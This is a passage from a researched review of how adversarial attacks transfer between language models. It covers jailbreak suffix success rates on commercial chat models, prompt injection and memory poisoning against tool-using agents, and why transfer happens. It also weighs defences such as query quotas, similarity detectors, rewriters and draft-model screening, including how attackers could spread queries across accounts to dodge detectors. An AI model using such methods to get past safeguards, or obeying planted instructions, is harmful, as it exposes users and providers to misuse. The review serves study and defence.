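GPT-3.5 has stayed easy to attack. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a single suffix made on Vicuna-7B succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5, though the test requests included the 25 used to make the suffix, which may have raised the rate slightly. The paper describes the success rates on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash as low, so GPT-3.5 is a poor stand-in for commercial models in general.

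*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes made for Llama-2 succeeded on only 9.0% of requests to that model, but on 17.0% of requests to GPT-4 and 15.5% to GPT-3.5. The paper takes this as a sign of fundamental weaknesses that models share. But a suffix that failed on Llama-2 had no success to transfer, so many of the answers must have some other cause. GPT-4 might have answered some of the requests without a suffix, as it did with 8.0% of those in the 2023 test.

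*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) shows the sharpest change between model generations. Transferred suffixes of the 2023 type succeeded on 31.33% of requests to GPT-4.1 and on none to GPT-5. GPT-4.1 answered 16.33% of the requests without a suffix, so the suffixes added 15 points by Meade and colleagues' measure. Every other established attack in the comparison, including readable prompts, also scored zero on GPT-5, so its resistance isn't specific to gibberish. The paper's own method still succeeded on 18.67% of requests to GPT-5.

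Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested a different goal with a stricter measure of success. They targeted agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and calendars. The attacker hides an instruction in a message or document that the agent will read, with gibberish around it to make the agent obey. The attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the instruction, for example by sending an email, and a program checks this without interpreting an answer.

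The adversarial gibberish worked on Qwen3-4B, the small open model used to make it, in 24.1% of attempts across 80 combinations of user task and attack. It also worked on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between 1.9% and 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The low success rate on Qwen3-4B limits how much could transfer, but it doesn't explain the drop to almost zero.

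A direct attack did better on GPT-5. It used GPT-5 to write readable instructions and revise them after seeing the target agent's responses, and it succeeded about 5% of the time. Hofer and colleagues also report that at least one of four attempts succeeded 30% of the time. These two figures can't describe the same attempts, since four attempts at 5% each add up to 20% at most. Either way, an attacker who wanted to hijack GPT-5 had to query it. For this attack, the evidence goes against the TextBugger study's 2018 conclusion that transfer makes call limits easy to avoid.

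### Prompts that aren't gibberish

Other kinds of prompt have transferred better to recent models. *JailBound* (2026) tested prompts made on the open model Qwen2.5-14B. On average, they succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models weren't always harder to attack, as the prompts succeeded less often on the older GPT-4.1 (29.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.2%).

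*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 conversation templates that had fully succeeded on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and sent them unchanged to newer Claude models. Seven (17.5%) worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and six (15.0%) on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are true transfer rates because all 40 templates had succeeded on gpt-oss-120B, but they are imprecise, since 7 out of 40 is compatible with anything from about 9% to 32%. gpt-oss-120B was also the judge of whether the templates worked on the Claude models.

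How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses attacks on agents from a public competition. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

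A rough baseline for that comparison is how often an attack works again on a model it has already broken. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of successful attacks worked again when repeated. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 therefore worked on some other models about as often as a repeated attack works on its original target.

Ball and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with suffixes, which transferred better from Llama 3.2 to the less resistant Qwen than from Qwen to Llama. This comparison covers only two models, so the asymmetry could simply mean that Qwen is easier to fool. The competition gives better evidence that the source model matters, because attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B transferred at rates of only 25% to 64% even to the other vulnerable models.

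Attackers who use a local surrogate are at a disadvantage because open models were generally among the more vulnerable in the competition, and attacks made on vulnerable models transfer poorly to robust services. The attacks that transferred best were ones that had broken a commercial model, and developing those requires querying that model.

A cheaper model from the same company is another possible surrogate. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. Attacks made on GPT-5-mini worked on GPT-5 between 0% and 70% of the time, depending on how the agent stored its memories. With one type of memory, the success rate fell from 80% on GPT-5-mini to 70% on GPT-5, and with another it fell from 85% to zero. The attacker pays less per call than on the larger model, but every trial still passes through the provider's servers.

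### Which commercial models researchers have tested

The table lists the rates for recent commercial models. The studies used different requests, surrogates and judges, so small differences between rates are not meaningful. A dash means that no study gives a rate.

| Model | Gibberish strings | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.3% | 29.5%, 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0%; under 2% on agents | 18.7% |
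| GPT-5.1 | – | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% on agents | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% to 7.7% on agents | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 47.5% |

GPT-5 is the newest commercial model here with a published rate for gibberish suffixes meant to elicit answers a model would otherwise refuse to give, and that rate comes from a single paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have rates only for hijacked agents. Even *SALSA*, from November 2026, tests only two commercial models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. None of these studies covers the successors to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had announced by autumn 2026.

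## Why a text that fools one model fools another

Suffixes made on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5, a model from a different developer, but suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't work reliably on the 13-billion-parameter version. Any explanation of transfer has to fit both results. Researchers have proposed four main causes, and several can act at once.

A text that fools one model may fool another because both learned from similar data and picked up the same accidental links between words and labels. If so, attacks should transfer between different architectures, transfer less when the training data differ, and be possible for someone who has the data but no surrogate. The two models may also split text the same way, so that a misspelling breaks the same word for both. Transfer should then drop when only the tokenisation changes. If one model started from the other's weights or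 learned from its answers, transfer should rise with the amount copied. Finally, models trained separately may develop similar internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a network turns a text before producing an output. Some attacks should then transfer even between models that share nothing else, and more should transfer when the representations are more alike.

Much of the evidence is correlational, and models that are alike in one way are usually alike in others, so it is hard to tell which similarity causes transfer. An experiment that changes one supposed cause and measures transfer again gives stronger evidence.

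### Overlapping regions and nearby boundaries

The general theory comes from images, where researchers can measure distances. The fast gradient method moves an image in the single direction that raises the loss fastest. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many other directions would also work. They looked for directions at right angles to one another, so that none is a mixture of the rest. If a direction needs only a fraction α of the best direction's effect to change the label, the largest possible number of such directions is

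k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where d is the number of input values. With α at 0.2, for example, there can be 25.

For handwritten digits, the team found about 44 directions per image in which a change fooled one small network, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Adversarial images therefore fill large regions, which makes it likely that the regions of two models overlap. But the overlap varies a good deal, and between two convolutional networks only about 2 of 15 directions transferred.

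The decision boundaries were also close together. An attack had to move a digit by 1.64 on average to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from that point. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks moved digits by up to 5, enough to cross both. When they trained the second network on adversarial examples, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop the attack. They infer that such training can spoil the gradients that a direct attack relies on while barely moving the boundary. The distances also show why attacks that change an input more tend to transfer better.

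*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) concludes from this account that testing a model against every attack that could transfer to it may be infeasible. That seems right, but the account doesn't explain why separately trained models have boundaries in nearly the same place.

### Shared data

One explanation lies in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues calculated the difference between the average harmful program and the average harmless one in a malware collection, then shifted each program along that difference without using any model. The collection describes programs by 1,000 features that are either present or absent, much like words in a text. Changing fewer than 10 features on average cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. Yuan and colleagues' word-count rules apply the same idea to text.

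Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give this explanation its best-known form. They call any function f that turns an input x into a number a feature. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if this remains true after the worst permitted edit δ:

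E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Training rewards a model for relying on a feature that improves accuracy on ordinary inputs, even if the feature is not robust, meaning that a small edit can make it indicate the wrong label. If two models rely on the same non-robust feature, that edit fools both.

To show that fragile features are real patterns in the data, the researchers slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, until a network put each one in a chosen wrong class. They then trained a new network only on the altered photographs, labelled with those wrong classes. The labels looked like mistakes to a person, but the new network classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned to do this from the small alterations.

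This result complicates the idea of accidental links. A model trained on other film reviews wouldn't learn that "toilet" is a negative word, so an attack exploiting that link should fail when the training sets differ. But a fragile pattern that also predicts the labels of new examples is common to that kind of data, so models trained on different samples should learn it too. The evidence from text suggests that attacks exploit both kinds of pattern. Attack phrases for film reviews and gibberish for translation models both transferred between models trained on different texts, but the phrases lost roughly half of their effect or more.

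Ilyas and colleagues tested the link to transfer less directly. They used a network called ResNet-50 to make the mislabelled photographs, then trained five architectures on them. ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those photographs. This is a correlation across five architectures, and an architecture could score high on both measures because it resembles ResNet-50 in some other way. The researchers changed the training data but measured the effect on accuracy, not on transfer.

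*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. This seems even likelier in text, where attacks often change words that a reader would also notice, such as "awful" in a review.

Training two models on the same data doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples will transfer between them, as Tramèr and colleagues showed. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial digits transferred between them. The researchers then changed two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can tell the digits apart by multiplying the two values, but a linear model can't. After retraining on the altered digits, both models were still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer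 worked on the other.

The two models were trained on the same images, so transfer must have depended on which patterns each relied on. Real datasets seldom contain a perfect cue that only one kind of model can use, but a milder version of this difference could occur in text, since an LSTM can use word order that a classifier that only counts words ignores.

### Shared input processing

The best evidence that tokenisation affects transfer is Yuan and colleagues' ranking, in which a difference in tokenisation reduced the PWWS attack's transfer more than any other difference did. This is probably because all models with a fixed dictionary replace words they don't recognise with the same "unknown" word, however differently they work after that.

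This explanation predicts less for newer models, which split unfamiliar words into known pieces. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) found that an attack phrase made for GPT-2 also worked on OPT-350M, and that such phrases transferred across several models with the same tokenisation method. The study didn't vary the tokenisation while keeping the rest fixed, so other similarities between the models may explain the transfer. The failed transfer between the two Llama 2 models also shows that identical tokenisation isn't enough for an attack to transfer between chat models.

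### Shared weights and copied answers

The extraction experiments described earlier suggest that sharing a target's public weights and learning from its answers both help.

An adversarial text can transfer even when the model used to create it hasn't learned from the target's output. Wallace and colleagues' control network learned from human translations instead of Google's, and attacks built with it still had some success. Copying does help to explain why texts that fooled Vicuna also fooled GPT-3.5, because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

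### Similar internal representations

Testing this explanation requires a way to compare the insides of models that may have different numbers of layers and neurons. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, gave 10,000 harmless prompts to each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others whose representations were closest to it in that model. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbour pairs for two models, their similarity is

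m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

which is 1 if the models agree about every neighbour and 0 if they agree about none. The prompts were harmless, so the measure shouldn't depend on how the models refuse.

The team then applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers per prompt from every model. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The team used a prompt's average score on the source model as its strength, and its highest score on the target model as its success. For each pair of models, they calculated how well strength on the source predicted success on the target.

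Model pairs with very similar representations never had weak transfer by this measure, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. A prompt that barely works on the source model may fail on a slightly different target, which is probably why strength matters, as overshooting does with digits.

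The 20-model comparison can't establish that similar representations cause transfer. Models from the same family usually also share training data and tokenisation, and either could produce both the similar representations and the transfer. The transfer measure also shows how well success on the target model can be predicted, not how often attacks succeed. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so their result can't explain one-way transfer, such as when attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on weaker models but attacks on those models failed on Claude Opus 4.5.

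They then ran an intervention on three pairs of models from different families, training one model in each pair (the student) on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair with the largest gain, where a Qwen model was trained on a Gemma model's answers, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two.

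Transfer from student to teacher rose in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for suffixes made on the student. This is the clearest demonstration for chat models that making a surrogate more like its target increases transfer. Angell and colleagues published the transfer scores only as graphs, so the gain is hard to compare with those in other studies.

The cause is still uncertain, because training on another model's answers changes the student's behaviour as well as its representations. The similarity of the two models' representations jumped early in training and then levelled off, and the team acknowledges that transfer didn't follow the same pattern. Training may also have changed which jailbreaks counted as strong on the student. If only the most effective ones still qualified, their average success on the teacher would rise even if the models had become no more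 alike. Training the student on a third model's answers would be a useful control.

Subhash and colleagues proposed a more specific, geometric version of the same explanation, in which a seemingly meaningless attack phrase acts like the text it was made to produce because the model represents the two in nearly the same way. They tested this on the smallest GPT-2 with a phrase that makes the model write racist text. In the model's final layer, the phrase and its variants lay close to racist sentences, including ones not used to create the phrase, and further from friendly sentences about the same groups.

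The phrase should also work on other models if they represent it similarly, but the team compared representations only in GPT-2. They call the reason for transfer an open problem. The distances come from a simplified map of the representations, and such a map can mislead. The phrase also wasn't entirely meaningless, since it ended with a word for a racial group. When the team replaced that word with each of 100 random English words, only five of the resulting phrases still led to problematic output.

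### What a suffix does inside a chat model

Ball and colleagues studied successful suffixes on Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. A research assistant checked 2,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them. Few suffix studies check their judge this carefully. But an error rate of about 1% could still matter on Llama 3.2, where only 1.4% of attempts succeeded in one test.

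Their measurements start from a refusal direction, v. To find it, they averaged a model's internal activations over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. Earlier research had shown that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests. The "suffix push" measures how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal:

push = ⟨a(request), v⟩ − ⟨a(request + suffix), v⟩

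Here a is the activation at the end of the prompt, and the angle brackets measure how far it points along v.

Push was the most consistent predictor of whether a suffix made for one request would work on another. Considered alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in push was associated with about 4 times the odds of success on Llama 3.2 and about 35 times the odds on Llama 2. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction also predicted success on its own, but its effect was small when the predictors were combined, and it was negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes were less likely to work on requests that the model already represented as close to refusal, except on Llama 3.2, where the effect was not significant. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

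Nearly all of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on a single model. The only pair of different models was Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but successes in the other direction were too rare to analyse. Push is also close to a measure of success itself, because a suffix that moves a model away from refusal is likely to get an answer. It doesn't explain why a suffix made on one model should move another.

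The team tested two of these properties by changing how they made suffixes for Llama 3.2. Favouring push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and favouring movement at right angles raised it from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts. Rewording requests to bring them closer to refusal or further from it had only a slight effect. These results support the idea that both properties help cause success, but these tests were also done within single models.

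Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studies attacks that fail to transfer between Llama 2 models. Lin had each model complete a statement about the intent of a prompt, removed parts of the prompt in turn, and measured how much the completion changed. Lin defined each part's importance as its share of the total change. In one example, a 19-token suffix made on the 7-billion-parameter model accounted for 63% of the importance on that model but 35% on the 13-billion-parameter model. Most of the lost share shifted to the words of the harmful request, and the larger model refused. For readable text placed around the same request, the share fell from 67% to 43%.

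Lin attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the search had tuned the suffix to the exact weights of the smaller model. In support of this, swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share from 63% to 40% even on the model it was made for. These figures come from a single request, so they don't establish how often this happens, but they fit the lack of reliable transfer that Meade and colleagues found between the same two models.

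### The cases compared

In five of these studies, changing a suspected cause of transfer between models changed the transfer. Yuan and colleagues varied tokenisation, He and colleagues varied the public model, and Wallace and colleagues varied the source of the translations. Tramèr and colleagues changed the patterns available to the two models, and Angell and colleagues changed whose answers a chat model had learned from. The explanation based on representations has the weakest causal support, because no study has changed representations while leaving behaviour alone. The results on transfer from Ilyas and colleagues and from Subhash and colleagues are correlations.

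The table lists the main cases. Only rows from the same study can be compared directly, because the studies define their rates differently. Several classifier rates include texts that the target misjudged before any edits. The GPT-3.5 figure is a share of all requests, including those where the suffix failed on the surrogates, and the MAGE figure is the share of machine-written texts that the detector missed. "Task only" means the models do the same job and have no other known link.

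| Study | Surrogate | Shared element | Target | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Linear digit classifier | Training images | Quadratic classifier | Over 60%; none with the planted cue |
| Li and colleagues | Logistic regression | Possibly training comments | Perspective | 38.1% |
| Yuan and colleagues | LSTMs | Training texts | BERT group | 19.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | BERT group | Training texts, similar design | BERT group | 39.6% |
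| Wallace and colleagues | Model trained on human translations | Task only | Google | 8.8% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Copy of Google's service | Google's answers | Google | 17.5% |
| He and colleagues | BERT-large copy | Target's answers, tokenisation | BERT-base classifier | 37.2% |
| He and colleagues | BERT-base copy | Target's answers, public weights | BERT-base classifier | 47.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Three toxicity classifiers | Task only | OpenAI moderation endpoint | 21.7% |
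| Cheng and colleagues | RoBERTa-Large detector | Task only | MAGE | 85.8%; 38.4% with plain rewording |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco models | ChatGPT's answers | GPT-3.5 | 47.4% |
| Meade and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Developer, tokenisation | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | No consistent transfer |
| Angell and colleagues | Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers | Answers to harmless prompts | Gemma-2 27B | Higher than before training |
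| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Task only | GPT-5 agents | Under 2% |

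## What query limits stop and which other defences work

How much an attacker can do with a limited number of calls depends on how often texts transfer. Yuan and colleagues reported success rates and query counts for AG News, so we can roughly estimate how many successes 1,000 calls would yield by each route.

| Method | Calls per text | Successes, average of 63 models | Successes against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
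| PWWS, direct | about 176 | 4 | 2 |
| GA, direct | 381 (498 on BERT) | 2 | 1 |
| Transfer from one surrogate | 1 | 354 | 210 |
| Rules from word counts | 1 | 396 | 197 |
| Rules from the six-model ensemble | 1 | 690 | 330 |

At 175.6 calls per text, PWWS can attack 5.7 news items. It succeeds on 69.1% of them, which gives 3.9 successes. The transfer and rule-based methods don't call the target while preparing a text, but submitting the finished text still takes one call.

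These estimates assume that the attacker has at least 1,000 texts and doesn't mind which get through. The single-surrogate rate of 35.4% covers only texts that had already fooled the surrogate, so at PWWS's success rate the attacker would need about 1,450 originals to produce 1,000 such texts. The direct attacks need a service that returns confidence scores. The most doubtful assumption is that the surrogate and the target were trained on the same texts, as all of Yuan and colleagues' models were.

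Transfer still needs far fewer calls per success than PWWS when its success rate is lower. Wallace and colleagues' control network, which had learned nothing from Google's answers, fooled Google 8.8% of the time, which would give 88 successes from 1,000 calls. PWWS needs 254 calls per success on average, so transfer needs fewer whenever more than about 0.4% of the finished texts fool the service.

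Charging per call has the same weakness. Google's rate in 2021, as He and colleagues applied it, was $1 per thousand calls. At that rate, each successful attack would have cost about 25 cents with PWWS and about 0.3 cents with transfer.

A limit does cap the number of texts an attacker can submit. Ten calls a day would allow three or four successful transfer attacks a day, compared with one successful direct attack every 25 days. But when someone posts abuse on a forum, the forum calls the moderation service through its own account. A quota on the attacker's account with the service limits how many tests they can run there, but only the forum can limit how many comments they post.

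A query limit also makes it harder to check a text in advance. An attacker with 100 finished texts and a transfer rate of 35% doesn't know which 35 will work. If they could query the service freely, they could test all 100 and post only the ones that work. Otherwise they have to post all 100, and the 65 failures may get their account suspended.

### Several candidates for one text

An attacker who needs one particular text to get through might prepare several versions. If each of k versions had an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula used earlier for suffixes. With five versions and p at 35%, that is 88%.

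The true figure is probably lower, because some texts are harder to disguise than others. Suppose that any version of an easy text succeeds 65% of the time, any version of a hard one succeeds 5% of the time, and half the texts are of each kind. The average for a single version is still 35%. With five versions, the attacker succeeds on 99% of the easy texts but only 23% of the hard ones, or 61% overall. In general, if pᵢ is the chance for text i and p̄ is the average,

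average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ

The two sides are equal only if every text is equally hard. At the other extreme, 35% of texts always work and the rest never do, so extra versions add nothing. This calculation still assumes that versions of the same text succeed or fail independently. Versions made on similar surrogates tend to share the same edits, which lowers the figure further.

Retrying a text also takes more calls per success than sending one version each of many different texts. In the example with easy and hard texts, an attacker who retries and stops at the first success makes about 5.0 calls per success, because most of the calls go to hard texts, compared with 2.9 for an attacker who doesn't retry. A query limit is therefore a bigger obstacle for someone with one message to place than for a spammer.

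### How long extraction takes

Model extraction needs many calls at the start, so a query limit can delay it. The table shows how long one account would need to collect the training data for the copies described earlier, at one call per second and under a quota of 1,000 calls a day.

| Copy | Calls | One call per second | 1,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog classifier | 7,098 | 2 hours | 7 days |
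| AG News, reduced data | 11,200 | 3 hours | 11 days |
| AG News | 112,000 | 31 hours | 16 weeks |
| Yelp | 520,000 | 6 days | 17 months |
| English-to-German translation | 4.5 million | 52 days | 12 years |

A limit of one call per second would not have affected Wallace and colleagues' plan to scrape a translation service, because they assumed each machine would take five seconds per sentence. It would also do little to stop a patient direct attacker, who could still make 86,400 calls a day, enough for about 340 successful attacks with PWWS.

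The daily quota is much stricter, but only for someone with a single account. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns against its models. That many accounts, at 1,000 calls a day each, could collect the translation data in under five hours. The difficulty of opening accounts is therefore the service's main protection.

A strict quota can stop a direct attack and delay extraction for as long as the attacker lacks enough accounts. If a ready-made surrogate is good enough for the attack, the quota reduces successes only in proportion to the drop in texts submitted.

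### Detectors that look for similar queries

A provider can also check the content of a customer's queries rather than their number. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed storing each customer's recent queries and checking whether new ones closely resemble them. The paper tested this on an image classifier that returned only labels. A small network turned each image into a list of numbers, and the detector used these lists to measure the average distance from a new image to the 50 nearest in the customer's history. If the distance was too short, the provider cancelled the account and the attacker had to open another.

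One attack took about 325,200 queries per image and set off the detector 6,377 times. Another took 14,720 queries and set it off 288 times. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries and clears its history after each alarm. The attacks still succeeded every time, but each adversarial image would have used up hundreds or thousands of accounts.

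Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. These attackers disguised each query, for instance by brightening or rotating the image, but could still infer the answer they wanted. Every such attack that worked caused at least a hundred detections on average. The false alarms are harder to judge, because the team chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images and acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Otherwise, a legitimate customer who sends thousands of images could wrongly lose their account.

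*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster detector that compares queries across all accounts. It reduces each image to a small set of hashes (short codes computed from samples of the image) and flags a query that shares enough hashes with any earlier one. It detected most attacks within two to six queries and flagged over 90% of the queries in every attack but one. The paper reports under 2% for Chen and colleagues' detector, about the rate produced by one alarm per 51 queries. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept switching accounts.

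Both studies used images and attacks that take thousands of queries, whereas attacks on text take far fewer. An attacker who needs 176 queries per news item could avoid Chen and colleagues' detector by switching accounts every 50 queries, which would take four accounts per item. TextFooler needed about 24 queries per sentence pair in Yuan and colleagues' test, so one account would be enough. Blacklight looks more promising for text because it can react to the second or third query, but its developers left text to future work. Honest customers may also send near-identical texts more often than near-identical images, for example when they check successive drafts or letters based on a template.

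The fingerprints may be vulnerable too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) demonstrates a simple attack on Blacklight's similarity measure. The paper proposes a detector that also tracks how the confidence scores change over a run of queries. On mixed traffic, this detector had a false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for other leading detectors, and caught slightly more attacks. A 6% rate is still high for a service with many honest customers.

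These detectors have little evidence to detect in a transfer attack, because the attacker sends each text only once and the texts needn't resemble each other. Chen and colleagues say their method can't detect attacks that make no trial queries, and they suggest combining it with adversarial training on examples made on other models. Blacklight's developers give the same advice. They also say surrogate attacks have low success rates, a claim that is hard to reconcile with many of the rates for text classifiers.

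Some attacks that do query the target would also go unnoticed. Pal and Tople looked up about 1,000 different words one at a time, and a detector that looks for near-duplicates would not flag those queries. Transfer attackers are noticeable mainly when they send several versions of the same text.

### Mixing transfer with a few queries

An attacker can also start with a text made on a surrogate and send more queries to the target only if that text fails. The attack on the surrogate will already have identified words that probably matter, so the search on the target may be short.

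On AG News, if 35.4% of the finished texts work at once and the attacker runs a full PWWS attack on the rest, each text takes 114 calls on average and up to 80% succeed. That is about 143 calls per success instead of 254. The 80% is probably optimistic, because it assumes that PWWS does as well on the leftover texts as on ordinary ones.

A shorter search would save much more. If 15 extra calls made half of the failed texts succeed (both numbers are invented), the attacker would succeed on 68% of texts at about 16 calls per success. Transfer alone takes 2.8 calls per success, so a spammer would gain nothing from the search, but someone who needs to get one particular text through would nearly double their chances.

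A limit on near-duplicate queries would hamper this attack more than a limit on all queries, because the 15 extra queries are versions of one text. Chen and colleagues tested their image detector against attacks that included some combining queries with a surrogate model. They concluded that, across all the adaptive attacks, an attacker could weaken the detector but not defeat it completely.

### Rewriting texts before classification

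Quotas and similarity detectors do little against a single finished text, so a provider also needs defences that act on the text or the model. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, ATINTER, to undo adversarial edits before a text reaches the classifier. They trained it on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool a BERT sentiment classifier, each paired with the original. They also included the half-finished versions from each attack and unaltered texts that the model had to leave unchanged. Because the training covers synonyms, ATINTER can repair whole-word replacements, which the spelling checker in the TextBugger study mostly missed.

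The provider doesn't have to retrain the classifier, and one rewriter can be used with several classifiers. The table shows how the rewriter trained for that BERT classifier performed with other models and tasks. The last two columns give the share of TextFooler's attacks that failed.

| Classifier | Task | Without ATINTER | With ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Same film-review sentences | 5.0% | 25.1% |
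| DistilBERT | Same film-review sentences | 2.9% | 17.8% |
| ALBERT | Same film-review sentences | 4.2% | 19.0% |
| BERT | MR film reviews | 10.7% | 29.3% |
| BERT | AG News | 18.2% | 30.8% |
| BERT | Inference between sentences | 1.1% | 2.8% |

The average gain on the three other models was 16.6 percentage points, and their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one point. But TextFooler still succeeded at least 75% of the time on each of them. The rewriter hardly helped on the inference task.

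A rewriter trained on AG News itself did much better on that dataset, where 73.0% of TextFooler's attacks failed and the average number of queries per attack rose from 334 to 520. At these rates, a direct attacker with 1,000 queries would succeed about 2.4 times against the unprotected classifier and 0.5 times against the protected one, so rewriting makes a quota more effective.

Larger rewriters also stopped more attacks. Averaged over five attacks on the film-review sentences, the share of attempts that failed rose from 21.9% with 60 million parameters to 45.9% with 3 billion. ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text in the team's tests, compared with 22 for SHIELD, which retrains the classifier instead of rewriting the text. The larger rewriters would presumably be slower still.

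These tests don't measure protection against transfer. The rising query counts suggest that the attacks searched against the rewriter and classifier together, so they could discard any edit that the rewriter undid. A text made on an unprotected surrogate hasn't been through that selection, so ATINTER might well undo more of its edits. But the attacker could train a similar rewriter locally and keep only the edits that survive it. Gupta and colleagues didn't test an attack aimed at the rewriter itself. They expect such an attack to be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's output scores, but they advise anyone using ATINTER to check.

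### Screening prompts with small models

Transfer can also help the defender. If a prompt that breaks a large chat model usually breaks small ones too, a provider can try each prompt on a small model first and check the answers for harm. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built on this idea. A "draft" model with only 125 or 135 million parameters generates 20 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 2 then checks them, and the service refuses the prompt if it flags more than 15% as unsafe. The customer never sees the drafts, so their quality doesn't matter.

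The defence can work even if the small model fails only some of the time. In the team's tests, harmless prompts almost never led to an unsafe draft, so two or three unsafe drafts among 20 would already be suspicious. The direction of transfer also helps the defender. In the competition on hijacking agents, attacks that broke the most robust model also worked on many weaker ones, but the reverse was rare.

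Cai and colleagues tested prompts made on three open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Up to 88% of the prompts made with GCG, the method behind the 2023 suffixes, transferred to a draft model. AutoDAN, which produces more readable prompts, had a transfer rate of at most 53%, and most of its rates were below 20%. With the better draft model, the filter missed 57% fewer GCG attacks than Llama Guard 2 did when reading only the prompt, but less than 8% fewer AutoDAN attacks. The paper's headline figure of 32.4% is the average of these two reductions.

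The filter also missed 17% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when given the large model's actual answer. The standard deviation was 45%, though, so the filter must have done worse in some settings.

The filter took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject a malicious prompt, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for reading the prompt alone. Waiting for the large model to answer and then checking the answer could take more than five minutes. That comparison overstates the filter's speed advantage, because the team ran models of up to 72 billion parameters on a single processor, and a commercial service would answer much faster.

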